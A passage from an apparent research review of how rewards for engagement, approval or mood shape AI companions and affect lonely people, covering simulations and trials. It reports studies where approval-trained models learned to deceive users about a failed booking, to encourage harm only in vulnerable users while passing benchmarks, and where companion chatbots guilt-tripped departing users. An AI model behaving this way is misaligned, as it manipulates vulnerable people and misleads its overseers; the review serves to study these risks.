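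More planning led to fewer addicted users. With β at 0.5, users who revised their plans 50 times per step also found the best policy sooner, on average, than users who revised them once. The recommender learned which of its four kinds of content users found most rewarding, and Bolis and colleagues conclude that it can steer users towards addictive behaviour. The evidence that it can steer users is weaker than the evidence that it learned what they found rewarding, because the reported results don't compare it with a recommender rewarded for the user's health.

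Bolis and colleagues call any user who is not following the optimal policy "addicted." This includes users who have not yet had time to learn, and it would include users who avoided social media more than was good for them. The results are better read as showing how many users failed to find the best way to behave in the simulation.

In the version most relevant to loneliness, the probability of reaching the Healthy state is zero throughout. Many more users became addicted, both with pure habit and with an even mixture of habit and planning. Bolis and colleagues interpret this as the effect of imperfect knowledge, in that the user cannot see that a healthier state exists. A chronically lonely person who expects company to go badly may be in a similar position. But purely habitual users (β = 0) do no planning, so imperfect knowledge should not have affected them. The rise in addiction among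 these users suggests that the change affected the simulated world itself, and if there is no healthy state to reach, heavy use is less clearly a mistake.

### Other people in the model

The simulations described so far each model one user and a machine. In the five-day model, other people appear only as a number subtracted from loneliness, so a connection action always helps. The preprint *Personalizing Loneliness Interventions Using Individual and Social Contexts* presents an agent-based model, which simulates many people who affect one another. The "agents" are these simulated people, and the model includes no AI system. Each person has a level of mental health, with loneliness at the low end of the scale. That level depends on the person's baseline resilience, the tendency of their current state to reinforce itself, and the influence of others.

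The researchers intervened on each of the three mechanisms for chosen individuals and for varying shares of their contacts, then compared the outcomes with those without the intervention. Raising resilience helped consistently, particularly people of low socioeconomic status with moderately diverse networks. Interventions on self-reinforcement or peer influence had more variable effects and could do harm where a person's contacts were too alike or too fragmented. A person's similarity to the people around them predicted well whether they benefited, but their centrality in the network did not explain it.

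If something like this holds outside the model, a well-being agent must do more than choose connection over comfort. Suggesting a colleague's party may be good advice for one lonely user and poor advice for another with the same questionnaire score. A companion that learns about its user only through chat has little information about the people she would meet, and a simulator in which connection always works would not reveal this problem.

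The model's conclusions depend on how loneliness passes between people, and the usual evidence for that is surprisingly weak. Earlier studies of real networks found that lonely people cluster together, with a correlation extending to friends of friends and sometimes one step further. Châtel, Quax and colleagues (2025), in *Homophily and social influence as mechanisms of loneliness clustering in social networks*, tested three explanations for this. Each simulated person has a social energy e between 0 and 1, where low energy means more loneliness, and a sense k of how connected they are. Under each explanation, a different quantity changes a person's energy:

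- In the cognitive explanation it is k minus the average k of the person's contacts, so people grow lonelier when they feel less connected than those around them.
- In the behavioural explanation, contacts whose energy is below a threshold act with less trust and more hostility, which lowers the person's energy.
- In the emotional explanation it is the contacts' average e minus the person's own e, so moods converge.

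All three explanations reproduced the clustering, provided that people mixed mostly with others like themselves, so finding the pattern in real data does not help researchers choose between them. The explanations differ in how loneliness changes over time before the network settles, and Châtel and colleagues recommend measuring those changes instead of taking a single snapshot.

Research on companions faces the same difficulty. Suppose a survey finds that heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier than light users. A simulator could reproduce that correlation under any of three assumptions: chatting causes loneliness, lonely people chat more but chatting has no effect on them, or moving to a new city causes both. A close match between any of these simulators and the survey therefore wouldn't show whether the company should change its reward.

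### What an assumed harm can prove

Adorno and colleagues programmed their simulator so that comfort can harm the user. Their engagement-trained agents soothe her without helping her, which shows that an agent can learn to exploit a simulated person built that way. This cannot show that comfort harms real people, because the simulator would produce the same output even if comfort were harmless to them. Lehman likewise placed salient, useless cells in his adversarial world, and Bolis and colleagues attached aftereffects to prolonged use, so their results have the same limit.

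This conditional result can still refute one argument against a separate reward for well-being. A developer might argue that contented users come back, so an agent rewarded for return visits will learn to make them content. One simulated user for whom this fails is enough to refute the argument as a general rule. But simulations cannot establish how often it fails among real users, and a developer who believes that comfort mostly does people good can accept all of these results without changing anything.

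A simulation can also show whether a particular algorithm would find the exploit with a realistic amount of experience, which a proof about optimal policies leaves out. Thousands of runs on a simulated user with four states is generous, since an agent that talks with one woman once an evening gets only 365 tries a year.

### A simulator fitted to trial data

Exercise research has gone further in replacing invented numbers with measured ones. In *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026) prepared an agent for ADAPT, a trial with people in cardiac rehabilitation. Twice a day from Monday to Saturday, the agent decides whether to send a suggestion to be active. Its reward comes from a weekly questionnaire about how the person feels about physical activity, so each score covers twelve decisions.

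The problem resembles the choice between comfort and connection because a suggestion can have opposite effects at different times. In the benefit pathway, a suggestion makes activity more appealing or gets the person walking, which improves that week's score. In the burden pathway, too many suggestions make the app seem less useful, so the person engages with it less, and the score falls a week after that. An agent that learned only from immediate responses would not account for this delayed burden.

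Liu and colleagues estimated the strength of both pathways from an earlier micro-randomised trial, in which each decision to send a participant a suggestion was made partly at random. Days with a suggestion should therefore differ from days without one only by chance and by the suggestion itself. In a log of ordinary chatbot use, days with more use may differ in other ways, since people write more on bad days. Of the 43 participants who completed the trial's 12-week active phase, the researchers excluded eight with too little data and seven whose scores were always high. They built one simulated person from each of the remaining 28.

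To check the fit, they ran each simulated person 100 times and calculated the share of the real participant's measurements that fell inside the range containing 95% of the simulated values. This was 92.7% for the weekly score, 89.9% for step counts, 93.8% for how people expected activity to feel, and 97.7% for measures of engagement with the app and wristband. These figures are encouraging but easy to overrate, because the comparison uses the same participants whose data shaped the simulator, and a wide enough range will contain almost any measurement.

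The researchers then tested several versions of the agent in 200 simulated trials, each with 75 people over 36 weeks. They ran the full set of trials in each of three environments. In the first, they used the effects as fitted. In the second, they strengthened the burden pathway until the average effect of suggestions was small, and in the third, they strengthened the benefit pathway until the average effect was large.

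A weekly discount factor of 0.9 did better than 0.5 in all three. A weekly factor of 0.5 is about 0.91 per day. An agent with that factor would have been patient enough to choose connection in every version of the five-day model, but it was too impatient for simulated people whose responses came from data. The daily thresholds in a hand-written model can therefore badly mislead us about how patient a real agent must be.

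With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, the standard agent did no better than sending suggestions at random. Although it had a sensible reward and a long horizon, it learned almost nothing from 36 weekly scores per person. Adding a bonus for increases in the app's perceived usefulness did not help either. The only version that beat random sending combined that bonus with a method that divides each weekly score among the twelve decisions before it, using what the person did after each one. Its gain was small except in the environment with the large effect.

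For a companion, the well-being scores would be late and noisy. A simulator that gives both agents an exact reward after every step hides this disadvantage, because it tests what each reward favours but not how quickly an agent can learn from it. In practice, the engagement agent could have settled into comforting users before the well-being agent had learned anything.

A simulation fitted to data still depends on the modeller's assumptions. Experts drew the diagram of what can affect what, and the data set only the strengths of the links they had allowed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test how much their results depend on the diagram. They also note that the signal for burden was weaker and observed less often than the signal for benefit. This is a concern for simulations of lonely users, because slow harm is the most disputed effect and would probably be the hardest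 to estimate.

### Tests for a simulated lonely user

A convincing simulation of loneliness would vary its assumptions widely and report where its conclusion reverses. It should test a range of strengths for accumulated harm, including zero, and the benefit of connection should sometimes take months to arrive or never arrive. It should also vary the link between loneliness and use, since the conflict between rewarding engagement and rewarding well-being depends on it. The exact numbers matter less if engagement-trained agents behave badly across most of that range, but if they do so only when harm is severe, the conclusion depends on whether severe harm is realistic.

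The simulator should also include users whom comfort helps, such as someone who can get through a passing lonely mood with an evening's chat, or someone too anxious to ring a friend until she has been calmed down. An agent rewarded for engagement helps such users by comforting them, at least if it heavily discounts future engagement. An agent that discounts it very little might withhold comfort, because a user who recovers will need fewer conversations.

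Leaving these people out would also bias the test of well-being rewards. If comfort harms every simulated user, an agent trained on them can score perfectly by refusing comfort to everyone. It would then seem cold, or worse, to a recently widowed man who wanted company for an hour. A useful test would mix both kinds of user without labelling them, and measure how long the agent takes to tell them apart and how it affects each kind before then.

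Finally, the simulated users have to resemble people whose data the modeller has not used. A researcher could fit the simulator to some participants and predict the loneliness of others week by week, which is a harder test than matching one average or one correlation. The best data would come from a trial like the one behind ADAPT, in which a companion chose at random between a comforting message and a suggestion to contact someone, on evenings when either was appropriate. The trial would need to run long enough to detect slow harm. Liu and colleagues should soon face this kind of test. Their simulator is based on 12 weeks of data, and the ADAPT trial, due to begin in autumn 2026, will follow participants for about 36 weeks.

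## What do language models learn when trained on engagement, approval or a user's mood?

The simulated agents described so far choose from a short list of actions. A language model composes its own replies, so rewards can teach it behaviour that its designers did not anticipate. Companies and researchers have rewarded language models for engagement, users' approval and a simulated user's mood. None of the training experiments below measured loneliness. They provide evidence about how rewards affect models, but only indirect evidence about how AI companions affect people.

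### Engagement on a live app

Chai Research runs an app where people talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) built an engagement reward from the app's chat logs and tested it on live users. Their chatbot was GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model now long outdated, but the method doesn't depend on the model's age.

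The logs held 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a reply from the chatbot. In the version that worked best, the researchers labelled a reply engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it. They trained a small language model to predict that label from the conversation so far. On the live app, the chatbot drafted four replies to each message, the small model scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring one. This method selects among replies without changing the chatbot's parameters, so it is not reinforcement learning. Irvine and colleagues describe it as a first step towards reinforcement learning with the same reward.

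A second label marked whether the user had asked the chatbot to write the reply again, and a third combined the two. A thirty-day test on new users compared each version with the same chatbot without a reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
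| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 users in 100 had stayed for a month before, the best version would have kept about 13. Choosing replies to keep people typing made conversations longest but did the least to bring people back. A reply can evidently get someone to send two more messages without giving them much reason to return, which resembles the difference between moreishness and value in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. A company that rewards its chatbot for return visits may therefore get one that does less to prolong conversations than if it had rewarded minutes of use.

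Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, and the gains had not levelled off at 24 million examples. Approval was a different target from engagement, since a reward model that predicted top star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, well within the margin of error.

Irvine and colleagues showed that an engagement reward can change how much real people use a chatbot. They measured use and ratings, but not mood, loneliness or contact with other people. They also did not analyse how the selected replies differed from the rejected ones, so the experiment does not show what the chatbot did to change use. The preprint has unfilled placeholders where a few minor results should be, so its smaller comparisons are less trustworthy than the thirty-day test.

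### Engagement from a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did look at what the models wrote. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience when selling products, campaigning for office and posting about the news. For the news task, a model wrote two posts about the same article. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated readers with different biographies, who each picked the post they preferred. They then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the readers thought of the two posts. "Engagement" here means winning such a comparison, which is closer to approval than to anything Chai counted.

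With the readers' thoughts included, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model 57.5% of the time, and Llama's won 52.4%. The paper's abstract reports that Qwen's gain came with 188.6% more disinformation. The percentage is large partly because the starting rate was low. El and Zou tested on 1,024 articles, so their rates translate into roughly these numbers of posts:

| Model and problem | Before training | After training |
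|---|---|---|
| Qwen, disinformation | 17 | 49 |
| Llama, disinformation | 80 | 57 |
| Qwen, encouraging unsafe behaviour | 16 | 19 |
| Llama, encouraging unsafe behaviour | 10 | 14 |

Disinformation nearly tripled in one model and fell by more than a quarter in the other, although both became more popular. The increases in unsafe encouragement were three or four posts in a thousand. With a second audience, described by facts such as age and income instead of biographies, unsafe encouragement fell slightly on average. The increase in populist rhetoric in the campaign statements is a more consistent finding, because it occurred in both models with both audiences. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

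El and Zou also showed the sales descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. Training that makes text more appealing to simulated customers can therefore make it more appealing to real ones. El and Zou did not test the news posts on real people, and they note that real users may know enough to penalise a fabrication.

Writing a post for twenty strangers has little in common with talking to one person every night, because the writer has to please most of the readers at once without knowing anything about them, while a companion can adapt to the person it is talking with.

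### Approval and the vulnerable few

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, for example by confirming their beliefs. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that training on users' approval could teach a model to manipulate and deceive users, not just flatter them.

The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that already had safety training, and let it talk with simulated users for one or two exchanges. Another language model decided whether each user would give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Training made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the researchers repeated the cycle with the updated model. In the setting closest to a companion chatbot, a user tells a chatbot therapist about a strong urge to take drugs, steal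 or be violent, and approves if the chatbot supports the urge. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging such users, and it eventually offered practical tips. In another setting, a travel booking failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to report that it had succeeded.

A model can be expected to learn to encourage drug use if every user rewards it for doing so, which is why Williams and colleagues made most of the therapy users sensible. The rest were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Each user had a short background, which hinted that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give the others proper advice. It also learned to do this when the background did not describe the gameable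 users as gullible.

The reward favors this behavior because a policy that uses the background to tell the two groups apart gets approval from both. Encouraging everyone would lose the approval of the 98%, and encouraging nobody would forgo that of the 2%. Nothing in the reward penalizes telling them apart, and a language model needs no extra mechanism to do it, because whatever users reveal about themselves is already part of the state.

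Some lonely people resemble the study's users who depend too much on a chatbot, but the researchers designed those users to approve of harmful responses. Few lonely people would thank a chatbot for recommending drugs. A milder danger is more likely, such as a chatbot getting a thumbs-up from a woman whenever it agrees that the friend who let her down isn't worth ringing.

Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity missed the problem. When Williams and colleagues ran them on the model trained with 2% gameable users, its scores were indistinguishable from the original model's, because benchmark questions don't contain the cues that set off the behaviour. Even a test on the true mix of users would dilute the effect. If a model went from never encouraging harm to always encouraging it with 2% of users, the overall rate would rise by only two percentage points. The researchers compare this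 to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, though no attacker planted this one.

Two remedies did not work well. Making ordinary safety examples up to 75% of the training data barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of the trip.

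The researchers chose settings where they expected problems, and no real people took part. They tried training over longer horizons, of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show whether manipulation grows with the horizon, as Carroll and colleagues' theory suggests. Harmful behaviour also emerged in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The company said in May that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. Offline evaluations and trials with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had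 said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the company's release tests measured sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, the episode does not show how much the ratings reward contributed. The flattery was also widespread enough for the public to notice within days, which might not happen if a model flattered only one user in fifty.

### Mood at the end of a chat

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, using the emotions of simulated users as the reward. A larger language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays each user from a script that sets a personality, a situation, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, DeepSeek-V3 estimates how the user would feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The conversation lasts at most ten turns, and the reward is the final score divided by 100. The model's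 instructions are to improve its friend's mood "or to make your relationship with them closer", so attachment to the chatbot counts as success.

On a benchmark of emotional-support conversations, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, and the share of conversations that ended with the user near the bottom of the scale fell from 76% to 9%. However, the benchmark uses the same kind of simulated user as the training, and by default the same model, DeepSeek-V3, simulates it, so much of the gain could come from learning which replies DeepSeek-V3 scores highly.

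*PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the released RLVER model on EQ-Bench3, a separate emotional-intelligence benchmark also judged by a language model. The model scored 61.8 out of 100, compared with 60.1 before training, and the untrained model reached 61.6 on its best run. The two benchmarks have different scales and scenarios, but a rise of 66 points on the simulator's benchmark and less than 2 on EQ-Bench3 suggests that most of the improvement was specific to the simulator.

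PERM scores single replies and keeps no running emotion score. A language model scores whether the trained model understood the user's feelings, whether its reply expresses that understanding, and how the user would receive it. The reward is the harmonic mean of these three scores, which heavily penalises one bad score. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.25 give 0.5, compared with an ordinary average of 0.75. A fourth judgement subtracts up to half a point for faults such as rambling and flattery. The resulting model scored 66.6 on EQ-Bench3, and over 70% of participants in a blinded user study preferred it. The penalty for flattery is a sensible guard against sycophancy. But one listed sign of a badly received reply is that the user feels unmotivated to continue the conversation, so the empathy reward also slightly rewards engagement.

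In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter companion model with two reward models. The first, used in emotional conversations, gives a reply a point only if it beats a middling reply written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second, used in everyday chat, favours replies that seem to come from a human. Raedler and colleagues list human-like features, which this second reward encourages, among the design choices behind dependence.

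All three rewards cover only one conversation or one reply, so they should favour comfort, as in the five-day model when the agent counts only tonight. One of RLVER's findings fits this prediction: training moved the model away from offering solutions and towards empathic conversation.

The same reply can sometimes provide relief and help with recovery. A simulated user whose goal is practical help should feel worse without it, and PERM's first score covers whether the model noticed a need for guidance or autonomy. A tactful suggestion to ring a friend might also lift someone's mood at once. But in each case the user has to welcome the help when it is offered, and a chronically lonely person who expects company to go badly may not. Training also doesn't simulate what happens to users after the conversation, so it cannot show whether any advice worked.

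### Language models as simulated users

Most of these experiments depend on a language model playing the user convincingly. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, tested how well such simulators judge an assistant's replies. They trained simulators on real ChatGPT conversations, whereas the usual approach is to instruct a model to act like a user. Each simulator wrote a private assessment of the last reply, with a rating from 1 to 5, before its next message.

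Naous and colleagues compared the ratings with labels that Gemini 3.1 Pro had inferred from the real conversations. The rank correlations, where 1 would be perfect agreement, were 0.37 to 0.42 for Gemma models told to act like users, 0.39 to 0.45 for the trained simulators, and 0.49 for Gemini 3.1 Pro told to act like a user. The best result is moderate, and it measures agreement with a language model's reading of the user. They also report that their trained simulators agreed better with ratings from real people than untrained ones of the same size did.

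Real users' messages contain little feedback for a simulator to learn from. Gemini labelled 14% of them as critical of the assistant, about 1% as praise and the rest as neutral. These users were also talking to a general assistant, and the study did not test whether a simulator can predict how a lonely person feels after a long evening's chat, let alone three weeks later. A simulator's errors matter more in training than in testing, because an agent that learns from a simulated user will also learn to exploit them.

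### What deployed companions do

Commercial companion chatbots have real users, but outsiders seldom know what the companies rewarded in training. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 conversation turns from GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the reward that would best explain an agent's choices in each state, and applied it to the chatbot rather than the user. A language model sorted the user's messages into five states, such as distress about something internal, and the chatbot's replies into seven actions, such as practical support or a follow-up question. The researchers then used the method to estimate how likely each chatbot was to take each action in each state.

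When users expressed internal distress, GPT-4.1 gave practical support more often than Character.AI (by 25 percentage points) and Replika (by 30). Replika asked follow-up questions 22 points more often than Character.AI. Only GPT-4.1 had data from repeated use. Over four weeks, it asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions, and when the distress was internal, it increasingly set boundaries or referred people to outside help instead of challenging them. Chu and colleagues see this as a loss of useful friction. However, a referral is fairly close to a connection action, so the trend is not simply a drift towards comfort. The trend could also have occurred without new training, because the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, so its input changed from week to week.

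The comparison between platforms is rough. The GPT-4.1 conversations come from a controlled study with 110 participants, while users of the other two platforms chose which transcripts to donate. Replika accounts for more than half of all the turns, mostly from a few very long conversations. The language model that sorted the replies missed about two-thirds of those in which the chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user elsewhere.

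Chu and colleagues say their method cannot recover a platform's training objective. The method finds a reward that fits the behaviour, but other rewards may fit just as well. Replika's questions could come from a reward for long conversations, a reward for understanding the user, or a line in its instructions.

The same uncertainty applies to companion chatbots that resist goodbyes. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) had GPT play a user on six companion apps, exchange four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then say goodbye. The study collected 200 replies from each app and identified six manipulative tactics. Some chatbots implied that the user's leaving would hurt them, some pressed the user with questions, and some carried on as though nobody had said goodbye. The tactics do not depend on a long relationship, since they appeared after only four exchanges.

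*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* covers much longer relationships. It draws on interviews with 16 people who had a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. Companions coaxed them into talking longer, claimed to need their care and pushed for a more intense relationship. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their companions online, which may favour dramatic stories. The interviews therefore show that such things happen, but not how often.

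Training a chatbot on engagement could make it beg users to stay, but the begging does not prove that it was trained this way. Language models learn from human writing, including much fiction in which lovers plead with each other not to leave. On Character.AI, users write the characters, and some have probably made theirs clingy. A company can also put the behaviour into a companion's instructions without any training. Rewarding a model for approval may produce it too, if users like to feel missed.

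Companies could help show which rewards lead to which behaviour by publishing the rewards they train on. Chai's experiment has a known reward but no account of what the chatbot did differently. The studies of goodbyes describe how chatbots behave when users try to leave, but the rewards used to train those chatbots are unknown. Running the goodbye script on each of the 15 versions that Nie and colleagues trained at Meta would show whether later versions try harder to keep users from leaving.

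## Does harm build up in real people who are lonely?

A learned habit of comforting people matters only if real people respond to comfort roughly as simulated users do. In the five-day model and in the simulation by Adorno and colleagues, comfort brings relief that fades, and repeated comfort leaves the user worse off. Since 2023, researchers have tested parts of this sequence in randomised trials, some with thousands of participants. The trials recruited adults in general rather than only lonely people, and the longest lasted about a month, so they could easily miss a harm that takes a year to develop or affects only the loneliest.

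### Relief after one conversation

De Freitas and colleagues ran the most direct tests of whether chatbots relieve loneliness immediately, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024 preprint; final version in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, 2026). In one experiment, they randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking with a chatbot, talking with a stranger from the same survey website, watching YouTube, or doing nothing. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

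| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25) among people who talked with the chatbot, and by almost the same amount among those who talked with the stranger. The fall among those who watched YouTube was small enough to be chance. The groups were small, partly because about half of the recruits were excluded for failing a check on whether they had understood the questions, though the results held when the researchers included them. A stranger on a paid survey site is also a weak comparison, since a friend might have helped much more.

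A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, tested whether the relief came from the companion's manner or just from chatting with an AI. Everyone talked to GPT-4, but its instructions varied. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with a formal assistant. It did not change significantly with a chatbot that would help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Feeling heard accounted for more of the difference than how well people thought the chatbot performed.

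Asking people about their loneliness both before and after a chat may hint at the answer the researchers want. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 713 people, and asked only afterwards. The companion group still scored lower on loneliness than the group with the limited chatbot, 25.6 against 36.9. Talking to a companion does relieve loneliness briefly, at least for the average adult in an American online sample.

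### What remains the next day

The same researchers ran a week-long trial. In one group, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each chat. In the other, 362 people only answered the loneliness questions once a day. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points after each chat, with the largest drop on the first day.

The relief seems to have worn off between chats. Across the week, the companion group's loneliness averaged 36.6 before their chats, while the group without a companion averaged 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. So people who had been chatting daily were no less lonely before their next chat. Loneliness fell in both groups, by about 0.9 points a day with the companion and 1.4 without it. De Freitas and colleagues suggest the daily check-ins may themselves have felt caring.

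This is close to the five-day model's comfort action, which lowers loneliness for that evening only. The trial showed no sign of harm building up either, but seven days is a short time to look for it. More people dropped out of the companion group (23%, against 14%), probably because chatting took longer than answering a few questions.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial with 981 adults. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice.

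People assigned either voice ended the month slightly less lonely than people assigned text, and people assigned personal topics ended it slightly lonelier than people who chose their own. The regression coefficients were only 0.03 to 0.04, with loneliness scored from 1 to 4. These differences do not reflect random assignment alone, because the analysis adjusts for how long people chatted, which was about 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 by text. Comparing people with equal minutes therefore means comparing unusually keen text users with ordinary voice users, and keen users may differ in other ways.

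Across all the groups, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

The more worrying result is that people who chatted for longer ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for where each person had started. Average use ranged from 1 to nearly 28 minutes a day. The trial randomised the kind of chatbot, but participants chose how long to chat, so its results on heavy use are correlational, like those of a survey.

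### Four weeks with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a trial that varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). The researchers recruited a sample of 2,028 adults that matched the UK census. Participants talked to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. To vary the chatbot's behavior, the researchers shifted the model's internal activity along one direction by an adjustable amount. Its replies ranged from cold and formal at one extreme to jokes, personal confidences and claims to have feelings at the other. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss personal matters or British politics.

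The table compares the versions that sought a relationship against those that avoided one. The first four effects are in points on a 100-point scale, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Measure | Average effect of seeking a relationship | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The advantage shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Mood after a chat | +2.5 | The benefit shrank |
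| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Sadness when chats ended | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Emotional health | 0.00 | Measured before and after only |
| Social health, including loneliness | +0.04 (could be chance) | Measured before and after only |

Participants enjoyed the friendlier chatbot less as the weeks passed and grew sadder about parting from it. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of wanting from liking, which psychologists also find in addiction. The coming loss of daily access is a simpler explanation for some of the sadness, because most of the increase came in the final week.

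Loneliness did not build up in the same way. The 95% interval for social health runs from −0.02 to +0.10 standard deviations, so any average harm from the friendlier versions within a month was probably small. Harm as fast as in the five-day model is implausible for ordinary adults having short chats, although the trial compared one style of AI with another, not with using no AI.

An average can also hide harm to a minority. If the friendlier chatbot had harmed only the loneliest fifth of participants, by a tenth of a standard deviation, the average would have moved by only 0.02 standard deviations. It would have moved by the same amount if the chatbot had harmed only the loneliest twentieth, by four-tenths of a standard deviation. The trial would probably have missed either effect.

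Talking about personal matters left people with slightly worse emotional health at the end of the month than talking about politics did, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with people in a separate trial who had talked to the chatbot only once. The politics group did better than those people, and the personal group did about the same. This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials. Kirk and colleagues conclude that emotional chats may be a missed opportunity more than a direct harm. That fits the five-day model, in which the main harm of comfort is missed progress.

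In the trial, moderately friendly versions scored highest for engagement, and they also produced the most attachment and the strongest wish for future AI companionship. An agent rewarded for engagement would therefore tend towards the degree of friendliness that people find hardest to give up. First impressions would strengthen this tendency, because the friendlier versions had their largest advantage in the first session.

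There is little evidence beyond four weeks. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, cite a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term relief of depression and anxiety but no significant long-term effect. Most of those trials followed people for eight weeks or less. Their own two-week study of 19 people had no comparison group. It found better mood after guided conversations and rising ratings of helpfulness, so the appeal of a supportive chatbot need not fade.

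### Does time with an AI replace time with people?

Displacement matters because the simulations assume that an evening spent with the agent brings a person no closer to friendship. The strongest evidence of displacement in real people is still *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, in which people who gave up AI for two weeks saw more of other people.

A second experiment found harm to relationships even though people spent no less time with others. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to one of three chatbots or to no chatbot. People with a chatbot discussed personal topics, such as relationships and habits, every other day for three weeks. One chatbot affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them.

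People with the affirming chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real social lives than the neutral group did (5.51 vs. 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20). They spent as much time with others as the neutral group did, but they had become nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends or family.

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to people comparing the AI with the people in their lives. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points in the affirming group. After talking to a chatbot that always seems to understand, people may be less impressed by a friend who listens fairly well. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the drop in satisfaction, because the study did not randomise the size of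 the gap. The satisfaction measure was also exploratory, though preregistered.

Ibrahim and colleagues' result suggests that an agent can lower W, the value of a user's alternatives in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, by making her time with friends feel less rewarding, even if it doesn't take up any of that time. A company could not see this in its usage figures.

The two experiments are compatible. Giving up AI removes all of its effects, including the time it takes. The affirming and neutral groups, however, both used a chatbot on the same schedule, so they were less likely to differ in how much time they spent with friends.

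*Living with AI Companions* covers a much longer period, and its participants had chosen a companion for themselves. The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who engaged more with chatbots spent less time with others in person (standardised coefficients of −0.14 to −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The product of these two links is small. Someone whose engagement was one standard deviation higher would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route.

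Calling this displacement goes beyond the data. The survey measured time with other people only once, with a single question at the follow-up, so the researchers could not tell whether anyone had started spending less time with others. Heavy users may have spent little time with people from the start. Those who used chatbots most intensively at the first survey were also less likely to return, so they were underrepresented in the follow-up.

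### Do lonelier people simply use companions more?

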